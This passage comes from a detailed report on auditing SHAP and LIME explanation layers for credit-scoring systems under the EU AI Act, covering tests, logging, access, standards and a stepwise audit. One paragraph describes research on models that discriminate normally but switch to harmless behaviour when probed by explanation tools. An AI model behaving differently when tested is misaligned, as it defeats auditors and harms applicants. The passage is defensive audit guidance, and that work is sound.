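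The second test changes the applicant's data slightly. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, made 20 slightly altered copies of each row and measured how far the explanation moved. They recorded the average movement and the largest:

max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over the altered rows x′

The largest value matters to a bank because a good average can hide one applicant whose reasons change completely.

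Pereira and colleagues evaluated LIME, SHAP and a simple removal method for faithfulness, stability and complexity on 32 tabular datasets. More accurate models did not always have better explanations, and explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the data and the distribution of the features. A vendor therefore can't cite its model's accuracy, or good results on another lender's data, as evidence that its explanations are reliable.

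An explanation layer can be stable without being faithful, for example if it gives every refused applicant the reason "insufficient savings". A faithful explanation also has to change abruptly where the model's score does. If the model adds 20 points after twelve months in a job, applicants with eleven and twelve months should get different explanations. The tester should also record the score, because a large change in the explanation is more suspicious if the score has barely moved.

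### Models with known reasons

A tester who builds the model can know the correct explanation in advance. For example, the vendor could run its explanation layer on the two-feature formula, with the whole population as the background, and check that it returns +12.5 for income and −12.5 for savings. This would catch many programming errors, but real credit models are much more complex.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a neural network on about 4 million artificial rows with three features. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step on a scale of 100. They then compared the results of six explanation methods with these true values, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The plain gradient scored 0.98, Kernel SHAP (a method for estimating SHAP values) 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

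These figures are not a fair ranking of the methods. The gradient is the model's slope, which is almost the same as the effect of one small step, so it was bound to do well. SHAP scored low partly because it measures something different, comparing the input with a background that may be far away. If the test defined the truth as the difference from an average applicant, a different method would probably score best.

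Under some definitions of a correct explanation, useless explanations score well. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) criticises OpenXAI, a benchmark that treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation for every case. A method can therefore score well by giving the same explanation for every case. According to the paper, methods that do this score better than SHAP in OpenXAI's published results, although they cannot explain an individual decision.

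Known models have also exposed a problem with suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but help a model use other features. Suppose recorded income includes a regional allowance unrelated to repayment. A good model subtracts the allowance, so an explanation may give it considerable weight. The explanation is faithful, but an officer who knows that the allowance is irrelevant might wrongly conclude that the model is faulty. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a high weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, does not necessarily mean that the model uses it to predict the outcome, because the model may only be correcting other features for it.

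*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various explanation methods gave weight to suppressor variables. It recommends routine simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. For a credit vendor, that means simulated loan files with realistic links between income, debt and arrears, like those Sudjianto and Burakov used to study comparison groups.

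### When explanation methods disagree

If no single test is decisive, a bank might run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues showed in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that these methods often disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found disagreements.

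The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Stricter versions also require the features to have the same rank, the same direction, or both. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on several models. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, perhaps because those records have 20 features instead of seven.

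They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. Participants most often said they chose a method because of its theory or how recent it was (33%), or because its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Of the fourteen who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

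These samples were small, and practice may have improved since 2022. But choosing the more intuitive explanation is still a mistake, because if the model has learned something strange, the faithful explanation should look strange too, and a bank that trusts its intuition will discard it.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. LIME's weights and SHAP values measure different things, and the two SHAP explanations of the refused applicant differ although both are correct. The bank should check whether both methods used the same model, scale and comparison group before deciding that one is wrong.

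Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model, so agreement may partly reflect how they trained it. Two methods can also share a flaw, such as relying on the model's responses to impossible applicants. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) nevertheless proposes a quality score for explanations in which agreement between SHAP and LIME has a weight of 30%. A bank using this score could raise it without making any explanation more faithful.

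### Whether the tests agree with one another

A faithfulness test can itself be unreliable. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed a way to measure this, called diagnosticity:

D = P(the test ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

A useless test would score about 0.5. The difficulty is in knowing beforehand which of the two explanations is more faithful.

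*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied several tests to SHAP explanations of models trained on Californian house prices. The explanations failed a basic faithfulness test in 6% of cases and a test of whether attributions respond proportionally in 51%, so a vendor could truthfully report either figure, depending on which test it chose.

Tests of written explanations have similar problems. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48% of explanations in one dataset, averaged over four language models. This is close to the 50% expected if each verdict were decided by a coin toss.

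*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared a metric for the faithfulness of language models' reasoning text with human judgements. Given one faithful and one unfaithful text, the metric rated the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, so a tester would have done better by reversing its rankings. The paper plausibly suggests that this happens because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when the tester removes some of its steps, which makes those steps look irrelevant. Human judgements of reasoning text can be wrong too, but this result is a strong reason not to rely on a single automatic score.

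*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard card for each metric that includes the conditions under which the metric is known to fail. Both practices are sensible, but the bank still has to decide in advance which test matters most for its purpose, because otherwise it will tend to favor the tests that its layer passed.

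### A compliance score for explanation methods

A manager may prefer a single number that says how suitable a method is under the AI Act. Sovrano and colleagues offer one, built from their 1-to-5 ratings of ten methods. For each article, they calculate

score = average of w over the required categories

w = Σ λ r / Σ λ

The categories are faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Within each category, *r* is the method's rating for a property, divided by 5, and λ is 1 if the property is judged mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if only partly required. A method scores zero if it gives the wrong kind of explanation for the article. For example, a method that describes only the model's overall behaviour scores zero under Article 86, which concerns individual decisions.

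This is how SHAP gets its score for Article 86.

| Category | Ratings | w |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Includes only influential features: 5; misses none: 5 | 1.0 |
| Robustness | Stability: 4; resistance to manipulation: 4 (half weight) | 0.8 |
| Complexity | Uses few features: 3 | 0.6 |
| Score | | 0.80 |

SHAP ranks first, ahead of Anchors (0.68), which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, and RuleSHAP (0.67), which builds rules from SHAP values. It also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, with a score of 0.84. Its high rank is mainly due to its two 5s for faithfulness.

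Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights λ by up to 0.2, and the ranking stayed the same. But the expert ratings add more uncertainty than the weights. If SHAP's stability were rated 1, like LIME's, instead of 4, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just below Anchors. That rating would be harsh for exact SHAP values with a fixed background, but less so for estimates from small random samples.

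The loan example also casts doubt on the 5 that SHAP gets for missing no influential feature. With approved customers as the background, income gets a SHAP value of 0, yet the applicant would lose 20 points without the stable income. The score rates SHAP as a method, regardless of the background, the model or the applicant, so both explanations of the refusal would get 0.80.

The high rating for faithfulness does not contradict the proof by Günther and colleagues that SHAP is uninformative about arbitrarily complex trees. SHAP's mathematical guarantees cover how it divides up one applicant's score, whereas the proof is about using that explanation to draw conclusions about other inputs. Loan officers and applicants usually want to draw such conclusions, so a bank should not treat the rating as evidence that SHAP supports them.

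Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a way to find promising methods, not as proof of compliance. A vendor could use a score to shortlist methods, but it should not go in an audit file as a test result.

### Who chooses the method

All these tests leave choices to whoever runs them, and that person may have an interest in the result. A developer looking for a fault wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank defending a refusal may prefer the one that is hardest to challenge. In 2022, Bordt, Finck and colleagues called situations like the bank's "adversarial contexts" and argued that post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in them.

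Günther and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as evidence that explanation methods conflict and are sensitive to their settings. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this lets providers select explanations that are difficult to contest. In the loan example, the bank could defend either SHAP explanation, and an applicant who received one would not know that the other existed or whether the bank had tried other methods first. Providers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

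When errors are random, the interests of a bank and its loan applicants often overlap, since the bank loses business when it refuses people who would have repaid. Their interests overlap much less when an accurate explanation would expose the bank to a discrimination claim.

The purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of comparison group, as it does for refusal notices. Counterfactuals also leave less room for dispute, because anyone with access to the model can check them. But the bank can still choose which of several counterfactuals to send, and the applicant, who has no access to the model, cannot check it.

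The bank can reduce the problem by choosing the method, background and tests before it sees any results, and by recording its reasons. Someone with no stake in the outcome should then repeat the calculation with other defensible settings. If the main reason for a refusal changes, the report should give both reasons and the comparison behind each.

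## What auditors can inspect: records, access and standards

The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own product, so no independent party has to repeat the explanation layer's calculations before a bank starts using the system. Article 43(2), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, requires providers of such systems to follow a procedure called internal control. They check their quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the requirements, then declare that the system conforms. The procedure does not involve notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU countries authorise to assess products. The recitals of the July amendment on EUR-Lex confirm that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body.

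A layer that the bank adds itself gets even less scrutiny. The vendor's conformity assessment does not cover it unless the vendor planned for it, and the bank, as deployer, does not have to carry out its own. A supplier that advertises a "certified" layer probably means that it has a private certificate, which creates no presumption that the bank complies with the Act.

### Who can check afterwards

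Once the system is in use, the market surveillance authority can investigate. For banks, this is normally the national financial supervisor under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, although a member state can choose another authority. The supervisor gets full access to the vendor's documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as its tasks require, and can ask for remote access through an API. It can see source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted checks based on the vendor's data and documents or found them insufficient.

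These rules do not fit explanation layers well. They cover the vendor's development data, but a bank that compares refused applicants with its own approved customers uses a background dataset the vendor may never have held. The supervisor can still demand that dataset, because Article 74(1) extends the EU's general market surveillance regulation to deployers. That regulation lets authorities require relevant data and technical information and inspect premises unannounced.

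It is also unclear whether the file that stores the fitted model counts as source code. For a boosted-tree model, this file contains the trees, while much of the surrounding code may be a standard library, so an auditor usually needs the file more than the code. A supervisor could reasonably argue that the file is ordinary technical data, so the extra conditions for source code would not apply.

If the developer of a general-purpose AI model sells a system built on that model, such as an agent that assesses loan applications, the July amendment makes the AI Office the developer's sole supervisor. A bank that uses the system stays under its usual authority unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The AI Office can order the developer to give access to the system, explain it and retain data. It can also appoint independent auditors. If the developer refuses to submit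 to an investigation, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the developer's average daily income or turnover.

Article 77 originally let equality bodies, data protection authorities and others that enforce fundamental rights request documents directly from companies. Since the amendment, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the documents or obtain them from the vendor or bank without undue delay. They keep any direct powers under other laws, so a data protection authority can still use the GDPR to question the bank itself.

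The amendment left Article 77(3) unchanged. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed fundamental rights law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. An equality body could use these tests to check whether men and women with otherwise identical files get the same scores, and whether the layer gives them the same reasons.

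Vendors that breach their duties, including those under Articles 13 and 14, face the same fines as those for breaches of Article 26, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. In both cases the limit is the higher figure, except for small and medium-sized companies and, since July, slightly larger ones called small mid-caps, for which it is the lower. A bank that recalculates an explanation and presents it as the one its officer saw would risk the fine for misleading information.

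Internal auditors and outside auditors hired by the bank have no powers under the Act. They depend on what the bank holds and what its contracts allow. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires the contract to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. That law does not mention test queries or model files, so the bank should write these into the contract.

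### What the Act requires companies to log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the vendor's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

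The article sets a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Credit scoring has no such list, so the Act does not expressly require a bank's log to identify the loan officer.

The log may or may not have to include explanations, depending on how the vendor interprets "relevant". If the instructions for use tell officers to consult the explanation before they confirm a refusal, there is a good argument that the bank cannot monitor the system without a record of those explanations. The argument is weaker if the explanation layer is optional and officers rarely open it. In that case, a log of scores, errors and version changes could plausibly be enough.

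Articles 19 and 26(6) require the vendor and the bank to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A bank keeps them as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so it may have to keep them longer. If the bank kept logs for only six months, an applicant refused in January who complained in September might find that the log no longer existed.

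Both articles cover only logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. If another firm's explanation layer runs alongside the scoring system, the layer's records arguably fall outside both articles. Under Article 18, the vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but this documentation describes the product and doesn't record what an officer saw about a particular applicant. A bank could therefore comply with the logging rules and still be unable to reconstruct any explanation its officers saw.

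### What an auditor needs to recompute an explanation

The table lists the records that would make this possible, with entries for the refused applicant in the two-feature example. The times are invented. A file's hash is a short code calculated from its contents. In practice, the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Record | Example entry | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input, as the model received it, and its source | Stable income 1, savings 0; from the application form | Tell a wrong explanation from a wrong input |
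| Output | Score 50, threshold 60, refusal recommended | Check that the model still gives this score |
| Model version | Hash of the model file | Run the right model |
| Layer version and settings | Exact SHAP values, two features | Tell a software change from an error |
| Background dataset | Whole population, with the date of the data | Reproduce +12.5 and −12.5 instead of 0 and −30 |
| Random seed | None, because the calculation was exact | Repeat an estimate based on random samples |
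| What the officer saw | Score and bar chart, from 10:14 | Check whether the explanation was on screen before the decision |
| What the officer did | Opened payslips at 10:15, confirmed refusal at 10:19 | Judge whether anyone reviewed the file |

The bank should keep both the original application and the version the model receives. Credit software often converts an application before passing it to the model, for example by replacing a missing income with zero. An auditor would need both records to see that the income was missing and that the model received a zero.

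It should also store the explanation itself, along with everything needed to recompute it. Recomputing the explanation lets an auditor check whether the layer calculated it correctly, while the stored copy is evidence of what the officer saw. Without that copy, the bank could still produce an explanation after a complaint, but nobody could tell whether this explanation matched what was on the screen.

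SHAP values take up too little space for storage costs to justify not keeping them. At eight bytes per number, the values for an applicant with 300 features take up 2.4 kilobytes, so a million explanations fit into 2.4 gigabytes. Screenshots need more space, but the bank can instead store the displayed text and numbers, along with the version of the screen.

Recomputed exact SHAP values should match the stored copy except for rounding. For a sampled estimate, the auditor should first use the original seed to check the record, then try new seeds to see how much the explanation varies. Text from a language model may be impossible to regenerate, because the model may give a different answer each time and its developer may have withdrawn it before the audit. The bank therefore has to store such text when the layer generates it, along with the prompt and the model version.

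### Protecting the log and the people in it

A bank facing a claim has a motive to improve its records, so an auditor needs some way to detect changes. One method is a hash chain, which links each record to the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, and H is the function that calculates hashes. If someone alters the third record, the third hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But a bank that controls the whole log could recalculate them all. To make this detectable, it can regularly send the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as its external auditor, who can later compare it with the log.

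The chain shows only that nobody has changed the records since that deposit. If the software wrote "payslips opened" whenever an officer clicked "confirm", even when the officer hadn't opened them, the chain would preserve the false entry. An auditor still has to watch officers process a few cases and compare what they do with the log.

The GDPR, however, requires the bank to collect no more personal data than it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. SHAP values linked to a named applicant and records of what officers opened and for how long are both personal data, and the records of officers' activity also allow the bank to monitor its staff. A defensible approach is to limit who can read the full record, keep it for as long as the applicant can bring a claim or regulators require it, and then delete it.

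To delete records without breaking the hash chain, the bank can add a long random number to each record before hashing it and put only the resulting hash in the chain. It can then delete the record and the random number and leave the hash in place. Without the random number, anyone could work out the applicant's row in the two-feature example by hashing all four possible rows and seeing which one matched.

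The background dataset is harder to deal with because it often consists of other customers' records. Suppose it contains four people, one for each combination of income and savings, and the bank has to erase the person who has neither. The average score rises from 50 to 56.7. If the auditor then recomputes the applicant's explanation, income gets +10 instead of +12.5, and savings get −16.7 instead of −12.5. With hundreds of people in the background, one deletion would change the numbers far less, but they still wouldn't match the original explanation exactly.

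The bank could use a background of artificial customers, which it can keep indefinitely if nobody can trace them to real people. Keeping the background makes explanations reproducible, but artificial customers may combine features in ways that real ones do not. Before switching, the bank would have to check that explanations based on the artificial customers are similar to those based on the real data.

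### What each kind of access can verify

Even complete records do not help much if the auditor cannot run the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access allows only queries. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how a company developed and deployed the system, such as documentation, code, data and internal test results. The paper mainly concerns the most advanced AI models, but the distinction also applies to credit scoring.

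| What the auditor wants to know | Queries only | Model file and layer code | Documentation and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the counterfactual have led to approval? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the layer calculate the SHAP values correctly? | Only with the background data and settings | Yes, with the same additions | No |
| Is a region of stability free of refusals? | Can find a refusal but not rule one out | Easy for one tree, hard for hundreds | Only the vendor's claim |
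| Did this model version score the applicant? | No | Only with a recorded hash | Yes, if the log is reliable |
| Did the vendor try other explanation settings first? | No | No | Only if it recorded them |
| Did the officer see the explanation before deciding? | No | No | Yes, if the log is reliable |

An auditor can test every input to the two-feature model by querying it with four rows. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million combinations, and with several hundred nobody could test them all. Queries are still the best way to check a specific claim, such as the sentence in a refusal letter about how savings would change the score.

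The model might also behave differently during the test. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real data but switched to harmless rules when they received the kind of artificial rows that LIME and SHAP generate. On datasets that included the German credit data, the explanations then often pointed to harmless features. An auditor who inspects the model and its code could find the switch. An auditor who can only query the model should send real applications with small, realistic changes. These should preferably go through the same channel as ordinary customers' applications, because a vendor could otherwise direct test accounts to a different model.

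An auditor who has the model file can also calculate exact SHAP values for tree models, instead of estimating them from samples, and look up which branches produced a surprising score. But the file doesn't show why the vendor chose a particular background dataset or what officers were told about reading the chart. Casper and colleagues conclude that internal and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than queries alone, and that auditors should disclose what access they had. A report that an auditor "found no unfaithful explanations" is weak evidence if the auditor sent a hundred queries to a test server.

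Vendors have legitimate reasons to limit access, since they could lose their business if their model were copied. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. For instance, an auditor could run the model on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement and leave with only the results. For one credit model, this would probably cost less than any purely technical solution.

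### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Auditors can use cryptography to verify some explanations when the vendor won't show anyone the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LIME. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a code calculated from the model and a secret random number. The code hides the model but prevents the vendor from replacing it later. For each applicant, the vendor's software calculates the score, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is a short file that lets anyone check that the score and explanation came from the committed model, without learning the model's contents.

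If every applicant checks against the same commitment, the vendor cannot score people with one model and explain their scores with another. The system also has to stop the vendor from trying different random seeds until it finds an explanation it likes.

For neural networks and standard LIME, Yadav and colleagues needed at most 1.5 minutes to generate a 13-kilobyte proof and 0.12 seconds to check it. At 1.5 minutes per proof, a bank with 1,000 refusals a day would need 25 hours of computing on one machine. It could use several machines, or generate proofs only for disputed refusals and a random sample. The networks tested were small, and a commercial credit model with hundreds of trees could take much longer.

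A valid proof shows that the software followed the method, but the method may still not suit the applicant. In the two-feature example, the vendor could prove that it had correctly calculated a LIME weight of 20 for savings, although savings would raise this applicant's score by 30. A proof also would not show that the applicant's recorded income was right or that a loan officer had looked at the file.

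A supervisor has little need for such proofs, because it can demand the documents and, if necessary, the code. The proofs would be more useful to applicants, consumer groups and banks with weak contracts. But an applicant would also need someone with access to confirm that the published commitment belongs to the model the bank uses.

### What the standards specify

Technical standards could settle some of what the Act leaves open, such as which events a log must contain. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Companies that follow the cited standard are then presumed to conform to the rules it covers.

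For high-risk AI, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. These articles cover logging, transparency and human oversight, among other things, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26 or the right to an explanation in Article 86. Even when the standards are ready, the bank will not be able to show that it meets those duties just by citing one.

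| Document | Status | Subject | What it specifies about explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Cited in October 2026 | Provider's quality management system | Covers management processes, not the quality of individual explanations |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, May 2026 | Logging | No clause heading mentions explanations |
| prEN 18229-2 | Draft | Transparency | The likeliest place for rules on what providers must disclose about them |
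| prEN 18229-3 | Draft, August 2026 | Human oversight | Clauses on interpreting outputs and testing for automation bias |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in May 2026 | Logging of AI systems, internationally | A general framework for event logs, not a test of explanations |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Published | Explainability methods | Describes methods and where they apply; gives no presumption of conformity |

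Only EN 18286 has been cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard supporting the AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the citation to 14 October. The standard is written for organisations that provide AI systems, so it applies to the vendor, not to a bank that only uses the system. Article 17 of the Act requires the vendor's quality management system to include procedures for testing and record-keeping. An auditor can therefore ask how the vendor tests its explanation layer, but a vendor with a well-run management system can still approve an unsuitable test.

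The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows the purposes in Article 12. It has clauses on events that indicate risks, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after the sale and support for the deployer's own monitoring. It also covers storage, retention, log protection and privacy. As in the Act, only remote biometric identification has its own clauses on input data and the people who review results. A vendor could log explanations under the clause on supporting deployers, and the bank should ask for this. The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for some requirements, so a vendor will need both documents.

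The human oversight draft is the most relevant to loan officers. The contents page of the edition from DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), lists clauses on support for interpreting outputs, training material for overseers, and overload, as well as one headed "Testing for automation bias". If the final version makes such testing compulsory, vendors that rely on the standard will have to do more than warn officers about automation bias. That would go considerably beyond Article 14, which does not expressly require an experiment.

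ISO/IEC TS 6254 comes closest to a standard for explanation methods. It describes approaches that can meet different groups' needs, from developers to end users, at different stages of a system's life. A bank can use it to decide what to ask a vendor for. But a vendor that claims to follow it has not shown that its SHAP values are stable or that applicants understand its letters.

These choices of wording will affect what banks and applicants can expect, but the public cannot easily follow how the committee makes them. In an April 2026 letter, published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho recorded a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, that the agendas, minutes and composition of the AI standards committee were not public.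 The group also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

The Commission replied that it had monitored the drafts closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. It accepted responsibility for checking finished standards but said drafting was a private, consensus-based activity whose technical content it could not dictate.

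Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed their work before approving it. But she asked the Commission to use the means it has to encourage those bodies to be more open, and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

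For now, anyone who wants to know why the committee strengthened or dropped a clause on interpretation tools has to join its work. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication of the minutes and member lists, but that interested people could register with their national standards body and ask to take part.

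## A worked audit of a credit-scoring explanation layer

No EU authority appears to have published a protocol for auditing explanation layers, so the seven steps here are a proposal that draws on published experiments and on how banks already check their models. The bank's figures are invented, but the statistical methods are standard.

The bank handles 20,000 loan applications a year, and its scoring system, a boosted-tree model with 300 features, recommends refusing 6,000 of them. For each recommended refusal, the explanation layer shows the loan officer a chart of SHAP values and suggests a change that would have led to approval. The bank also uses this suggestion in its letter to the applicant. The bank has hired an outside auditor, and its contract with the vendor lets the auditor run the model file.

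### Step 1: Turn "explainable" into testable claims

No test result would clearly contradict a vendor's claim that its system is explainable. The auditor should replace that claim with ones that each specify a group of cases, a measurement and a threshold. For example, for at least 99% of refusals, the stored SHAP values match those an outsider calculates from the records.

Each claim should also be linked to a specific duty. A claim that SHAP values match is relevant to record-keeping under Articles 12 and 26(6). A claim about human oversight under Article 14 might be that officers who see the chart catch at least ten percentage points more errors than those who don't. The Act doesn't set a minimum improvement, so the auditor and the bank have to choose one and justify it.

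The explanations themselves also contain claims. If a refusal letter states that savings of "at least €2,000" would have been enough, it implies that no larger amount would lead to a refusal. Günther and colleagues call this property monotonicity. If *x′* is the applicant's row with €2,000 in savings and *e* is one extra euro of savings, the claim is

f(x′ + λe) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0

A single refusal at a higher amount would disprove it.

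### Step 2: Draw a sample the bank does not choose

The auditor selects the cases, because the bank could pick files that its staff had handled well. The bank first gives the auditor a complete list of the year's applications and deposits a hash of the list with a third party. The auditor chooses a random seed and draws the sample only after the bank has done both. To check that the list is complete, the auditor can compare it with a separate source, such as the number of refusal letters the bank's mailing software sent.

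If a share *p* of all explanations is faulty, the chance that *n* random cases contain no faulty one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 cases, this is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If an auditor tests 59 random cases and finds no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 cases with no failures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. If one of the 59 cases fails, the rate could be almost 8%. The auditor cannot fix this by drawing more cases until the result improves. A plan that allows one failure and keeps the 5% limit needs 93 cases from the start.

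Good layers are also more likely to fail an audit when the sample is small. If 1% of a layer's explanations are faulty, a sample of 59 cases has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. With 299 cases, the auditor can accept up to eight failures and still support a failure rate below 5%, and a layer with a true rate of 1% would almost always pass.

The right limit on the failure rate depends on how many people the failures affect. With 6,000 refusals a year, 300 people would receive a faulty explanation at a 5% failure rate, and 60 would at 1%. The auditor therefore draws more cases from the refusals, especially the borderline ones.

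| Group | Decisions in the year | Cases drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusals | 5,000 | 299 |
| Borderline refusals, up to 5 points below the threshold | 1,000 | 299 |
| Approvals | 14,000 | 59 |

A simple random sample of 657 cases would include only about 33 borderline refusals, where an officer's judgement is most likely to change the outcome. Faults may also cluster in the decisions that matter most. In Pathak's case study of a fraud detection system, 78% of the inadequately explained decisions involved transactions above $10,000. This was only one system, but a bank could have a similar pattern that an average would not show.

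### Step 3: Recompute the explanations

The auditor runs each recorded input through the recorded model version, calculates the SHAP values with separate code, and compares them with the stored ones. A case with missing records counts as a failure, because otherwise the bank could improve its result by losing files. In this example, all 657 cases match.

An auditor without access to the model might instead collect many decisions and their explanations, then check them for consistency. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many cases this would take. It treats an explanation as a simple rule plus a region around the applicant in which the rule is supposed to hold. To show that the rule is false, the auditor must find other applicants in that region whose decisions contradict it. The smaller the region, the more cases the auditor needs.

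With many features, these regions can be tiny. Suppose a region covers 20 unrelated features and, for each one, includes the half of applicants most like the person refused. Only about one applicant in a million falls within all 20 limits. At 20,000 applications a year, the bank would receive about one such applicant every 50 years.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, in typical settings with many features, customers cannot audit explanations by pooling their decisions, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their proof covers methods such as LIME but not SHAP, which does not specify the region where an explanation applies. This makes a SHAP chart difficult for an outsider to contradict. A vendor that refuses to share the model could supply cryptographic proofs like those in *ExpProof*, but the auditor would still need the vendor's cooperation.

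### Step 4: Test faithfulness and stability against fixed pass marks

Before seeing any results, the auditor records the tests, the pass marks and the reasons for them. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) likewise wrote their outcome measures and methods of analysis into a trial protocol before starting the experiment reported in *Credit where credit is due*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

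Neither the Act nor any standard cited so far sets a pass mark for explanations. Pathak's framework allows up to 25% of decisions to lack an adequate explanation. For the bank, that would mean up to 1,500 refusals each year, which is hard to defend to the people refused. The fraud detection system in the case study was within the 25% limit, at 23%, when auditors asked about a denied transaction that the company could not adequately explain.

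The auditor first tests the suggested changes. For an applicant whose letter suggests €2,000 in savings, the auditor enters that amount, checks that the model approves the loan, and then tries larger amounts. A tree model's score can change only at the amounts where one of its trees splits on savings. If there are 140 such amounts, at most 141 tests will cover every level of savings for this applicant. The other fields must stay fixed, so a field that changes with savings, such as the ratio of savings to income, would require extra tests.

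The pass mark is a failure rate below 1% in each group of refusals. None of the 299 suggestions for clear refusals fails, but 6 of the 299 for borderline refusals do. Simply pooling the cases gives a failure rate of 1.0%, which overstates the problem because the auditor drew extra borderline cases. Weighted by each group's real size, the rate among all refusals is

5,000/6,000 × 0% + 1,000/6,000 × 2.0% ≈ 0.3%

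The average still doesn't show the failure in the borderline group, where about 20 people a year receive advice that would not work. These applicants are the closest to getting a loan, so they are probably the most likely to follow the advice.

To test the SHAP chart, the auditor replaces an applicant's three leading features with values from a fresh sample of the comparison group. The average score should change by the amount the chart implies, to within five points. The chart fails this test in 5 of the 299 clear refusals, which supports a failure rate below the 5% limit.

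The auditor then makes small changes to each applicant's data. If the score moves by less than one point, the leading reason should stay the same. It changes for 8 of the 299 applicants, the most that the 5% limit allows.

The auditor also repeats the explanations with a second comparison group and reports the differences without grading them, because both sets of explanations can be correct.

Testing more claims increases the risk of wrongly passing at least one. For ten independent claims, each exactly at its limit, that risk could be 40%. Belton and colleagues divided their significance threshold by the number of comparisons to address a similar problem. With ten claims and a 5% limit, the same correction raises the required sample from 59 cases to 104, with no failures allowed in either.

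### Step 5: Plant errors in the officers' files

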